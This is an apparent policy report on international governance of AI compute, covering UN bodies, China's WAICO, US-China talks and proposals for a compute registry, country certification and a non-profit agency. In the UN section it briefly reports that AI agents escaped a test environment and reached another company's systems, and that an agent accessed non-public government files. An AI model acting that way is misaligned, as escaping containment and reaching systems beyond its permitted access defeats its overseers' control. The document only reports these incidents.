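The two countries went much further in a 1987 missile treaty, which allowed American inspectors to live beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and check what left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. TSMC's dominance would make a similar arrangement practical for AI chips, since inspectors at a few factories could count most of the world's supply before it shipped, though they would also need to monitor Huawei's suppliers.

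## The United Nations' AI bodies and China's World AI Cooperation Organization

The UN has a scientific panel on AI, a yearly conference on governing it, and agencies that write technical standards. It has no AI inspectors and no authority over who gets chips. In 2024 a UN-appointed expert group considered an agency with inspection and enforcement powers but decided not to recommend one yet. Since then, China has launched its own AI organisation in Shanghai, and the United States has rejected global regulation of AI while agreeing to discuss its risks with China.

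### Why the Advisory Body did not recommend an agency

UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up the High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023, with 39 experts from 33 countries. One of its tasks was to consider the functions, form and timeline of a new international agency for AI. The advisory body answered in its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024.

The experts wrote that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with reporting, monitoring, verification and enforcement powers, and that member states had little interest in an expensive new organisation. They also wanted proposals that the UN could carry out within a year. So they recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, a small AI office in the UN Secretariat and four other modest measures.

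The United Nations experts also doubted the comparison with nuclear energy. Their report points out that the IAEA deals with specific materials, many of them under state control, and with weapons that are expensive to build. They thought AI weapons would be neither expensive nor difficult to hide. That is a good reason not to inspect every use of AI, but a weaker reason not to inspect the largest training clusters, which cost billions of dollars and show up on satellite images.

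The experts did expect that an agency might become necessary if the risks of AI grew more serious and more concentrated. Possible triggers included the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control or contain, systems that nobody could trace back to a person, company or state, and signs of superintelligence. (The Trump administration's use of "super intelligence" for all AI presumably doesn't count.)

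Events in 2026 came close to meeting the first of these conditions. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that the UN's new scientific panel called this "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of a way that humans could lose control of AI. OpenAI contained the agents, so they were not uncontrollable, but the Advisory Body's wording requires only the prospect of uncontrollable systems. A government that wanted an agency could reasonably argue that the condition has been met.

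The experts recognised that governments might respond too late if they waited for a threat to appear. They proposed that the scientific panel watch for threats and warn governments. But after a warning, governments would still have to negotiate a treaty, hire inspectors and get them into data centres.

Even the agency they imagined for the future would not have decided who gets chips. Its possible jobs included setting safety standards, monitoring AI systems that could threaten peace, investigating incidents and verifying that countries met their obligations, but not licensing chips or training runs. They also said explicitly that their proposed fund for poorer countries was not meant to guarantee access to the kind of compute that even the richest companies struggle to get.

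### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

The General Assembly set the terms for two of the recommended bodies in resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any one country. The panel covers only non-military AI. Each year it must publish an assessment of the technology's opportunities, risks and effects, which should inform government policy without prescribing it, much as the UN climate panel's reports do.

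Guterres proposed the panel's 40 members, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments, companies, researchers and civil society discuss AI policy. It first met in Geneva in July 2026, and its main visible result was the panel's first scientific assessment. It will next meet in New York in May 2027. The General Assembly will hold an informal plenary on responsible AI on 15 December 2026 to build political support for the May meeting, but an informal plenary cannot adopt a resolution.

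A more practical initiative launched in Geneva was a network of nearly 30 centres in 19 countries that will help build AI skills, according to Fudan University's *Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building*. The network resembles one of the Advisory Body's other recommendations.

Neither the panel nor the Dialogue has any power over compute. They cannot enter a data centre, stop a shipment of chips or make a company report a training run. The panel could publish estimates of who has how much compute, but it would have to rely on public information and on what governments and companies chose to share, as Epoch AI does now. Such estimates might still be worth having, because the Indonesian or Brazilian government would probably give more weight to an estimate from a panel that 117 governments had voted for than to one from a research group in San Francisco.

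### The calls of September 2026

Several of the world leaders who met at the UN in September 2026 wanted more than a panel and a conference on AI. On 16 September, a candidate to succeed Secretary-General Guterres called for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons, according to an AFP report in Digital Journal, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). A secretary-general can promote such an idea but cannot create an agency. Candidates also need the Security Council's recommendation to be appointed, and the United States and China can each veto it.

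Five days later Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Twenty-two leaders signed it, including the president of the European Commission and the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany and Singapore. The United States and China did not sign. Australia had its own reason for concern, because an OpenAI agent had accessed non-public files on the country's Medicare statistics portal. A government review later found that the agent had not accessed sensitive personal data.

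The signatories want developers to test their models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to check them. They want governments to agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, help verify that developers meet them, and bring countries together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. The Turkish outlet Anews reported that Støre compared this institution to the IAEA.

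A model's abilities often become clear only after training, so an institution that met when a model crossed a capability threshold would be discussing a model that already existed. It could still ask the developer not to release the model. If governments wanted to prevent the training run, they would also have to give the institution information about compute.

On 26 September Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. He suggested the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) as a model for technical standards and the IAEA as a model for verification. He said the obstacle was that countries competing over advanced technology don't trust each other, so he wanted to start with comparable testing methods and reports of incidents that cross borders.

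By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration supporting Singapore's proposal. They want the General Assembly to pass a resolution opening negotiations. Biometric Update notes that such a convention would still have to settle whether one country must accept another's evaluation of a model, and whether an international body would have its own enforcement powers.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

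China has moved faster than the UN. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*, from the entertainment site Supercar Blondie, names all 29, and its list matches Reuters' count by region. Fudan University (2026) names seven more countries that signed on 31 July.

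| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
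| Latin America | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | none |

WAICO had 38 signatories by November. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* notes that none of the first 29 belongs to the G7 or the European Union. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit* reports that China's ambassador in Washington has invited the United States to join. It adds that observers see WAICO as a competitor to Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the supply chains for AI and chips.

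WAICO is an intergovernmental organisation independent of the UN, although its agreement commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter. Guterres attended the signing. In a speech the next day, he said AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

China has a strong position in the new organisation. It provides the headquarters and is the depositary of the agreement, so it keeps the official text and records who has joined. In November it became the first country to ratify the agreement. A foreign ministry spokesman said China would look after the organisation's operations in the meantime, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*.

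Russia accepted the agreement by a government decree that took effect on 26 November. The Russian site Klerk.ru gives the same date for the agreement itself, but it may have confused the two dates, so it is uncertain whether WAICO legally exists yet. Its internal structure also seems unsettled, since Iran proposed a special department for AI ethics at WAICO's first summit, in Beijing in November, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*.

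WAICO's stated objectives are to expand international cooperation on AI, increase access to AI technologies and services, and promote safe, ethical and trustworthy AI, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a summary by RCC, a telecommunications body of former Soviet states. None of these objectives would let WAICO count chips, inspect a data centre or refuse anyone computing power.

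Sharing compute is closer to what WAICO's members want from the organization. At the Beijing summit, an Iranian foreign ministry official called for fair and affordable access to computing power for all countries, and criticised technological restrictions and "unilateral coercive measures". Xi Jinping has separately proposed a shared cloud platform for BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. But China has only about a tenth of the world's AI compute and its companies are short of advanced chips, so it can share its open models much more easily than its hardware.

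Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia, three of WAICO's founding signatories, are among the countries that the American rule of November 2026 singled out for extra chip licensing. They have good reason to want another source of compute, but WAICO membership doesn't give them one. China is the only member that makes advanced AI chips in large numbers.

The Business Times argues that WAICO can shape how countries use AI without having authority. This is plausible for standards and training. A ministry that runs Chinese models and sends its officials to courses in Shanghai may well end up writing rules like China's. But refusing access to compute requires authority, or at least a large supply of chips.

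### Washington's objection and its talks with Beijing

The US government objects in principle to global governance of AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. President Trump repeated the point on 19 November 2026 at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. He called AI "almost completely good", with some bad elements that needed careful management, and said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and would not allow it, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

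There is a reasonable argument for the American position. Most UN members own almost no AI compute, so they would lose little if a UN agency set its limits too low, and some would be glad to see American companies slow down. But the United States itself regulates compute in other countries. On the day Trump spoke, an American rule on foreign data centres took effect that sets out which customers of companies in Thailand and Malaysia need an American licence. The United States objects to other countries having the same kind of power over it.

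Washington is more willing to talk to Beijing. When Xi visited the White House in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

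US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the plan on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings between them, and said nobody should have illusions about their differences.

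Trump and Xi met again for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. The Chinese account was vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua as reporting that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. The details of the incident channel were still undecided that day, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

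The Shenzhen agreement resembles part of what Sisson and Jiang proposed in September, including the problem that Jiang wanted to solve. Neither government has defined human involvement or said which military actions count as major.

The dialogue has a great advantage over any UN body because its two members have more than four-fifths of the world's AI compute. If they agreed to limit the size of training runs, or to let each other's inspectors into their data centres, the agreement would cover most of the relevant compute without their having to persuade 191 other governments. But they have put neither on the agenda, and Bessent confirmed after the Shenzhen meeting that the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. If the two did agree, other countries would have to accept a decision they had no part in making.

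### The case for a UN body

A UN body's main strength is its broad membership. The Advisory Body counted 118 countries that belonged to none of the seven most prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. Most UN members have no large computing clusters to regulate at home and no vote on American or Chinese policy, but they can vote at the UN.

Poorer countries take part in the UN's technical work, so their involvement is more than symbolic. An ITU study group writes security standards, and its work on AI agents grew from eight items to 25 in a year. At the group's June 2026 meeting, 29 of the 42 national delegations came from countries eligible for World Bank support. A body that wanted a common format for chip records or method of counting FLOP could use the same process.

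Legitimacy also helps enforcement. Smuggled chips pass through countries such as Malaysia, where investigators need the help of local customs officers and courts. A Malaysian government could probably defend inspections it had voted for more easily than checks that enforced an American rule. Countries that refused inspection would also have to justify their refusal to more than one rival power.

The February vote on the Scientific Panel shows that the UN can create an AI body even when the United States objects. The veto applies only in the Security Council. The General Assembly can set up panels, conferences and offices by vote, and a group of countries could found an agency by treaty.

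### The case against

The veto still matters once somebody breaks the rules. The General Assembly can't order a sovereign state to accept inspectors or to shut down a cluster, and the United States and China can each block such an order in the Security Council. A treaty binds only the countries that join, so it doesn't solve this problem.

The UN is also slow compared with the industry. The Advisory Body recommended a scientific panel in September 2024. The General Assembly set the panel's terms 11 months later and appointed its members six months after that, and the panel published its first assessment in July 2026. At the rate Epoch AI has measured, the largest AI data centre would have grown almost ninefold in those 22 months. BIS, by contrast, brought its rule on foreign data centres into force within three days of filing it.

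A permanent agency could work faster than a negotiation if governments let its staff or a small board adjust thresholds without a new vote each time. The IAEA's board can call for a special inspection without asking the whole membership. But governments would have to grant that authority at the start, and those with the most compute have the most reason to refuse.

An agency that dealt only with the largest clusters would have a few dozen sites to visit, so it would not need a large staff. That would help, because the Scientific Panel's 40 experts mostly have other jobs and the UN is trying to save money under a reform programme called UN80. Recruitment would be harder, since the agency would be competing with AI companies for engineers who understand these machines.

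The most serious weakness is that the UN does not control the supply of chips. It makes none, buys few, and has no law that binds TSMC or Nvidia. If a country ignored a UN limit, the UN would have to ask the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and a few others to cut that country off. Some UN agencies do manage while relying on countries for enforcement. The Advisory Body gives the example of civil aviation, where a UN agency sets safety standards and countries can deny access to airlines from places that don't meet them. This works because almost every country wants its aircraft to land abroad. The same approach could work for chips, but only with countries that import them. The United States doesn't need anyone's permission to use chips that its own companies design, and China is trying to reach the same position.

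A UN body would therefore have the most authority over the countries that need the least monitoring. It could do a lot about a hidden cluster in a small country that imports all its chips, but very little about one in Texas or Inner Mongolia unless the US or Chinese government agreed to let it in.

### Use and production

In a July 2026 essay, Gabriel Accascina, a former official of the UN Development Programme, argues that the UN has focused on the wrong side of AI. He says all its substantive work concerns the demand side, meaning how people use AI, how it affects them and how it might help poorer countries. The UN has no role on the supply side, where companies train, evaluate and release frontier models. It has no technical staff who could examine a laboratory's work and no arrangement for evaluating training runs.

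He is largely right, and the criticism applies to WAICO too. In its resolutions and recommendations, the UN tells governments how AI should benefit people, but others decide who gets it. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its two most capable models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone for 18 days. The Commerce Department then allowed about a hundred American institutions to access the most capable model. Europeans who had been using the models could complain but had no say in these decisions.

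Britain and the United States already test frontier models under voluntary agreements with the companies that make them. Accascina wants the UN to set up a small permanent evaluation unit, using existing resources such as its International Computing Centre, and to invite the companies to extend those agreements to the unit. The companies would get a certificate that the whole world could trust and might avoid making a separate deal with every country. The other 191 UN members would get some of the assurance that Britain and the United States now have.

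Several companies might well accept a UN evaluation unit, since Anthropic and OpenAI have already promised to let outside evaluators work inside their organisations. It is less clear that Washington would let them, because the unit would include many foreign nationals, whose access the American order cut off in June. Accascina replies that the United States and the Soviet Union also seemed unlikely to accept a nuclear agency in 1953, and that the IAEA existed four years later. But the early agency inspected very little, and the comprehensive safeguards he has in mind came only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970.

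His unit would also examine models rather than computing power, so it would address only part of his criticism. It could go somewhat further by asking each developer how many FLOP it used to train a model, and for the cloud bills or chip records behind the figure. This would give the UN some first-hand information about AI production without a treaty. However, it would cover only models that developers chose to submit, so a developer could keep a training run secret by not submitting the model.

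## Proposals for a compute registry, a certification body and a non-profit agency

If owners of large computing clusters had to register them, a developer would find it harder to hide a training run, even if it submitted no models for evaluation. In 2024 four researchers at a European think tank proposed an international consortium that would keep such a register. One 2023 proposal was for a body that would certify countries' regulation of AI, and another was for a non-profit agency backed by both companies and governments. A 2024 paper suggested that philanthropists fund an interim agency of this non-profit kind.

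| | Compute consortium | Certification body | Non-profit agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who joins | Any country, with the G7's backing | Countries, perhaps only a few at first | Governments, companies, universities and civil society |
| What it learns | Where large clusters are, who owns them, who uses them and for what | How well each country regulates AI | Whatever the participants tell it |
| What it can refuse | Nothing, though a later body might refuse compute | A certificate, without which a country loses trade | Only its endorsement |
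| Who pays | Not specified | Probably the member states | Foundations, for the first three years of the 2024 version |

### The Global Compute Registry

In *Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management* (2024), Behrens, Janků and colleagues asked the G7 to back an International Compute Governance Consortium, which its member states would run together. The Consortium would first find out who owns and uses large amounts of compute, then write standards for using and distributing it responsibly.

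Its main tool would be a Global Compute Registry. Suppose Canada has joined, and a company near Montreal owns a cluster of 20,000 H100s. The company's duties would go roughly like this:

1. It reports the cluster's location and its capacity, about 2 × 10^19 FLOP per second.
2. It rents 12,000 of the chips to a developer in Singapore. It verifies the developer's identity, then reports who the customer is, that the customer plans to train a general AI model, and what uses and risks it foresees.
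3. It rents the other 8,000 to a German drug company and files a similar report.
4. A year later it sells 5,000 chips to a buyer in a country outside the Consortium, and reports the transfer.

The Consortium would also publish a yearly report on how much compute the world has and how fast the total is likely to grow.

The Consortium's staff could calculate from the second report that the Singaporean developer might do about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days at 35% utilisation, over three times the European threshold. They would be relying on the owner to report the number of chips accurately and on the developer to state the purpose truthfully. They could no longer track the 5,000 chips after the sale unless the buyer's country joined.

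The Montreal company might not have to report its cluster, because the proposal gives no minimum size for a "large-scale" cluster. The proposal cites the American executive order of 2023 as a precedent, but that order covered only clusters above 10^20 operations per second, five times the capacity of the company's cluster. A lower threshold would be much more useful, because outsiders can already find the giant sites but have trouble finding those below 100 megawatts, and this cluster would use about 28 megawatts.

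The Consortium would also run a Compute Resource Impact Assessment to set the compute thresholds above which training counts as high-risk. It would adjust them regularly so that they would not become outdated as quickly as thresholds fixed by statute. The assessment would also study how the distribution of compute affects poorer regions and how much carbon dioxide clusters and chip factories emit. These subjects give countries without large clusters a reason to join, although a small staff could easily spend most of its time on them.

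Behrens and colleagues see the register as groundwork for a possible later organisation that would manage access to compute, to keep malicious or careless users from getting enough to do serious damage. This could make the register less accurate. A company has little to lose by reporting its chips honestly to a body that only counts them, but it might hesitate to report honestly if doing so could later lead to it losing them. The proposal includes no penalty for a false report, so member governments would have to write one into their own laws.

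The duty to report applies to clusters located or operating in member states. On Epoch AI's figures, a Consortium with every country except China could cover about 90% of the world's AI compute. If the United States also stayed out, it could cover only about 18%. The researchers accept that the plan needs some major countries outside the G7, such as China, and suggest recruiting through the G20, which includes China and India. A policy brief for T20 Brasil, a think-tank forum linked to the G20, likewise recommends a G20 agreement on compute governance. But China would have to tell a body that includes the United States where its clusters are, even though some of them probably contain smuggled chips, and it is hard to see what the Consortium could offer in return.

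Governments have since taken steps to collect some of this information themselves, through Malaysia's planned disclosure rules and the proposed American Chip Security Act. But the United States has revoked the executive order that the researchers wanted to build on.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

The second design leaves companies to their own governments and checks the governments. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, call the certifying body the International AI Organization. Two of the twelve authors worked at Microsoft, and others came from universities and research institutes. The scheme, known as jurisdictional certification, would work like this:

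1. A group of countries, possibly quite small, agrees on minimum standards for regulating frontier AI.
2. Each country passes the necessary laws and sets up a regulator to deal with its own companies.
3. The organisation checks that the laws meet the standards and that the regulator enforces them. If so, it certifies the country.
4. Certified countries ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They can also ban exports of AI chips to those countries.
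5. After a transition period, the organisation could make these bans a condition of certification.

The fifth step addresses a common weakness of trade sanctions, which often fail because each country would rather let the others bear the cost. A country that kept trading with an outsider could lose its own certificate and become an outsider too, so governments would have to collude to avoid enforcing the rules.

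Whether a country joins would depend partly on how many others already have. As an invented example, suppose a country exports $10 billion worth of AI-dependent goods a year, and meeting the standards would cost it $1 billion. If certified countries buy 5% of those exports, staying out costs it at most $500 million, so it has no commercial reason to join. If they buy 30%, staying out could cost it $3 billion. The founding group would therefore need to buy more than 10% of the country's exports to give it a commercial reason to join, and each new member would make staying out more expensive for everyone else.

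### Lessons from aviation and money laundering

Trager and colleagues take the idea partly from civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation safety standards, also audits how well governments supervise their airlines. ICAO's *USOAP REPORT 2022 2024* describes eight "critical elements" of a national oversight system and a programme that monitors them continuously, partly through an online system.

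ICAO sets standards but doesn't ground airlines. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses for itself whether a foreign regulator meets those standards. According to the FAA's *IASA Results Definitions*, airlines from a country that fails can keep their existing flights to the United States under closer surveillance, but they can't expand or change them. American airlines must also stop selling seats on those airlines' flights as their own. At the start of 2011, 22 of the 102 countries the FAA had audited were below standard, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*.

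The consequences fall on a country's whole industry. The FAA downgraded Pakistan after it emerged that hundreds of commercial pilots had fake licences, as airfreight.news' *U.S. FAA Faults Pakistan’s Civil Aviation Safety Standards* reports. No Pakistani airline could then add flights to the United States, even if its own pilots were qualified. Honest companies therefore have a reason to want a competent regulator, and AI developers in a country that wanted a certificate could have the same reason.

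The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989, does something similar for money laundering. It reviews countries' controls and publishes lists of those with serious weaknesses. Banks elsewhere then examine business with those countries more closely. The Task Force has only about 40 members, but many other countries adopt its standards because they think it is in their interest, according to *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). The G7 could start a certification body in the same way, without waiting for the whole UN to agree.

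In both cases the assessors learn a lot without inspecting every company. The FAA fails countries for reasons such as a lack of trained staff, poor guidance for inspectors or missing records. An auditor could look for the same problems in an AI regulator without seeing a model's weights. Trager and colleagues expect this to reassure countries that worry about protecting their companies' secrets. Countries with little expertise could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them.

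The United States has also accepted this kind of audit. AVweb's *ICAO Launches Probe Of U.S. Aviation Safety Infrastructure* reports that ICAO arranged for 12 auditors from ten countries to spend two weeks examining the FAA and other American agencies, the first such audit since 2007. Auditing a regulator is much less intrusive than inspecting a data centre, so Washington may accept it more easily, though it currently objects to any global regulation of AI.

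### Where certification would struggle

A national regulator can appear competent while a company in its country carries out an undeclared training run. Certification would reveal the run only if the regulator discovered and reported it, and a government might prefer to protect its leading AI company. Trager and colleagues suggest exploring a register of who owns specialised AI chips, with a unique identity for each chip. Auditors could then compare the register with the regulator's records.

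AI also changes faster than airlines. The Flight Safety Foundation notes that a country must prove it has implemented the aviation standards over a long period. If an AI regulator had to do the same for two years, the clusters it supervised would have grown so much by the time it was certified that its early record would no longer apply to them.

The import ban is the weakest part of the scheme. An airport can turn away a plane, but a customs officer can't tell whether an engineer used a model from an uncertified country to design a pump. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that global supply chains can make AI products almost impossible for a regulator to inspect without relying on other regulators' work. A ban on exporting chips is much easier to enforce because it covers a few products from a few companies. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement relies on the same leverage.

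That leverage mostly belongs to the United States. If it stayed out, the members would have to ban goods that use American AI, which would probably hurt their own economies more than America's, and they couldn't use American export law against anyone else. If China stayed out, a chip ban would add little, because American rules already keep the best Nvidia chips from it. A full import ban would put more pressure on China, but so many Chinese factories are likely to use AI that the members would have to exempt most of the goods or give up a large part of their trade. The scheme would most affect a country like Malaysia, which needs foreign chips and sells electronics to both sides.

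The scheme also leaves out AI that governments build for military or intelligence purposes. The stated reason is sensible, since private companies lead the field and arms control takes longer. But a government could take a cluster out of the scheme by moving it to the defence ministry.

Countries would also have to agree on what to certify. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that almost all of the twenty address the same four functions in similar terms but differ in nearly everything else. Seventeen define general-purpose AI, but only the European Union and South Korea both define it by a property of the model and add a numerical trigger. In some jurisdictions, the only relevant rules apply to one sector, such as finance. A certifier could probably find common principles quickly, but agreeing on a common compute threshold would take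 longer.

### What governments have done with the idea

The United States already judges other countries' export controls under its November 2026 rental rule, which is close to jurisdictional certification with a single government as the certifier. An international certifier would let Malaysia help write the standard and appeal a poor rating to someone other than the government that issued it.

The institution that 22 leaders asked for in September 2026 is closer to the original idea, though it would focus more on developers than on countries. Researchers have also begun to measure whether countries are ready to recognise each other's certificates. The criteria in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) include whether a country's accreditation body has joined an international recognition agreement and whether the country has signed an AI cooperation arrangement with another country.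 A country could meet both criteria without knowing where its large clusters are.

Trager later helped write *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI* (Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the G7 that calls for "enforceable guarantees" of safe and lasting access to compute, data, models and platforms. This offers poorer countries more than the 2023 scheme, which includes plans to share safe AI technology but relies mostly on what they would lose by staying out. Certification might attract more countries if it came with such guarantees.

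### The Marcus-Reuel agency

Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who helped write the certification proposal, had earlier joined Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of the AI industry, in calling for a different kind of body. In *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence*, published in The Economist in April 2023, they warned that AI could help criminals, spread misinformation and be used to design new toxins. They proposed a "global, neutral, non-profit" International Agency for AI, guided and supported by governments, large technology companies, non-profits, universities and society at large.

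The agency would look for technical solutions as well as rules. Marcus has argued since 2017 that some problems in AI are too complex for individual laboratories and not profitable enough for big companies. He wants a shared research centre like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. He also told the US Senate in May 2023 that AI needed licensing, auditing and safety reviews before release.

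Support from governments and companies would not give the agency authority over compute, so it would need another source of authority. It could use contracts like ICANN's and have chipmakers promise to supply only approved customers, but the chipmakers would lose sales. The contracts could also violate competition law, because rival companies that agree to refuse the same customers may be forming an illegal boycott. The chipmakers would probably need an exemption from governments.

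Governments could also give the agency's standards the force of law. More than 140 countries already require companies to use international accounting standards written by a private non-profit. An AI agency could similarly set standards for how developers count FLOP or describe a cluster. Each government would still decide whether to adopt the standards and what to do with a company that broke them, so governments would keep the power to refuse compute.

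If the United States or China stayed out, the agency could still open an office, do research and publish standards, but it would have no way to learn about clusters whose owners were unwilling to give it information.

### Would an agency politicise AI?

An agency that began as a technical body could become a place where governments fight over AI. To protect elections from misinformation, one of Marcus and Reuel's initial concerns, the agency would have to decide what counts as misinformation, and the losing side in an election would be unlikely to consider it neutral. Decisions about compute could be just as contentious. If a Chinese state-owned company applied for a cluster, the Chinese government would see a refusal as an American decision, while the US government would see an approval as a security threat. Companies represented in the agency might also use safety rules to keep out competitors.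 Trager and colleagues have similar worries about the organisation they propose and want its board designed so that nobody can use it for unrelated political ends.

Access to compute is already political, as the American export rules show, so a non-profit wouldn't be bringing politics into a purely technical matter. But it would be taking on decisions that governments can at least defend to their voters, and it would have no voters of its own. That is a strong objection to an agency that grants or refuses compute, but a fairly weak one to an agency that only measures compute and agrees on definitions, where disputes would tend to be less heated.

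### Philanthropy and the interim institution

*Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution* (Harris and Deb 2024), a paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI, proposes starting an interim institution before governments reach any agreement. One or more donors would give tens of millions of dollars to bring 50 to 60 experts together in one place for three years. The UN could take over the institution then or sooner.

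The institution's first job would be to help any legislature drafting AI laws, so that different countries' rules would be compatible. It would also write a prototype of a global standard for licensing and registering AI systems, so that governments could adopt a standard that had already been tested. Its third task would be to build an international version of the National AI Research Resource, an American programme that gives researchers access to computing, data and models.

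The budget is too small for much of this. If the donors gave $30 million and the institution hired 60 experts, it would have about $167,000 per expert per year, including travel and meetings. If it spent the whole gift on H100s at an illustrative $30,000 each, it could buy 1,000, a twentieth of the Montreal cluster, and would have nothing left for staff. Harris and Deb also want AI companies to be required to reserve some of their capacity for approved researchers. That could provide far more compute, but only a government could require it.

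Their main precedent is Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, who gave $1 billion for UN causes in 1997 while the United States was withholding its dues. Another is the Gates Foundation, which gave the World Health Organization $531 million in 2018 and 2019, second only to the United States. Both donors gave to organisations that already had members and a mandate, which the new institution would lack.

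Private money would let the institution move quickly, but it would also raise the question of whom it answers to. Deb is a managing director at Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation that funds work on technology policy, so he has an interest in the idea. He and Harris admit that philanthropic wealth "is never apolitical" and want checks on donors' power. They also write that China's overall approach to AI regulation is no model for democracies, although they see common ground on deepfakes. Chinese officials might reasonably doubt the neutrality of an institution proposed in that paper and started with American money.

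The case for a stopgap was stronger in 2024. Harris and Deb wrote that no intergovernmental body had a role in governing AI, and they expected the UN to take until the end of 2025 to set up a full AI office. The UN now has its scientific panel and its yearly dialogue, and China has WAICO. None of these provides a team of lawyers and engineers for a parliament that needs a bill checked within a week, so that part of the proposal would still be useful.

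### The case for a network

Kerry, Meltzer and two colleagues from Brookings in Washington and the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels call attempts to consolidate international AI governance "premature and ill-suited" in *Network architecture for global AI policy* (2025). They argue that AI changes quickly, that nobody understands it fully, and that a large central body would move slowly and suffer from the rivalry between the United States and China. They prefer many overlapping groups because if one fails, others can carry on, and governments can copy whatever works.

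Their best example began in 2016, when Japan proposed a study of AI to the other G7 members, who passed the work to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The OECD adopted principles for AI in 2019, which spread to 44 countries and became the basis for a G20 declaration. In 2023 Japan used its next G7 presidency to start the Hiroshima process, which within months produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. By early 2025, the process had the support of 49 governments outside the G7, and the OECD had developed a way for companies to report how they follow the code.

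Behrens and her colleagues also started from the Hiroshima principles when they asked the G7 for a registry of who has the chips. The G7's reporting system instead covers what developers do to make their models safe.

Kerry worked on ICANN's separation from the US government, first as an official and later as a lawyer. He and his co-authors see ICANN as proof that stakeholders can organise themselves and keep an international system running, though they accept that AI raises much broader questions of public policy and needs more government involvement. Meta and Microsoft, two of the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute, donate to Brookings, which says donations don't influence its findings. The argument should be judged on its merits, but those companies would find a loose network less restrictive than a body that could refuse them chips.

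A network is good at spreading ideas that governments already like. The spread of the OECD principles supports this, as do the talks between the United States and China, which began outside the UN. A network is worse at dealing with a country that gains by staying out. Kerry and colleagues themselves warn that differences between national rules let companies choose the most convenient country and can start a race to the bottom. Certification addresses that problem, though imperfectly, by making lax regulation expensive.

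In the Montreal example, the Singaporean developer might tell the OECD about its safety practices, and a government institute might test the finished model. Engineers in a standards body might have agreed on how to count FLOP. But unless Canada had its own reporting law, nobody in the network would necessarily hear about the 5,000 chips the company sold abroad.

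## EuroHPC and the sharing of publicly funded computing

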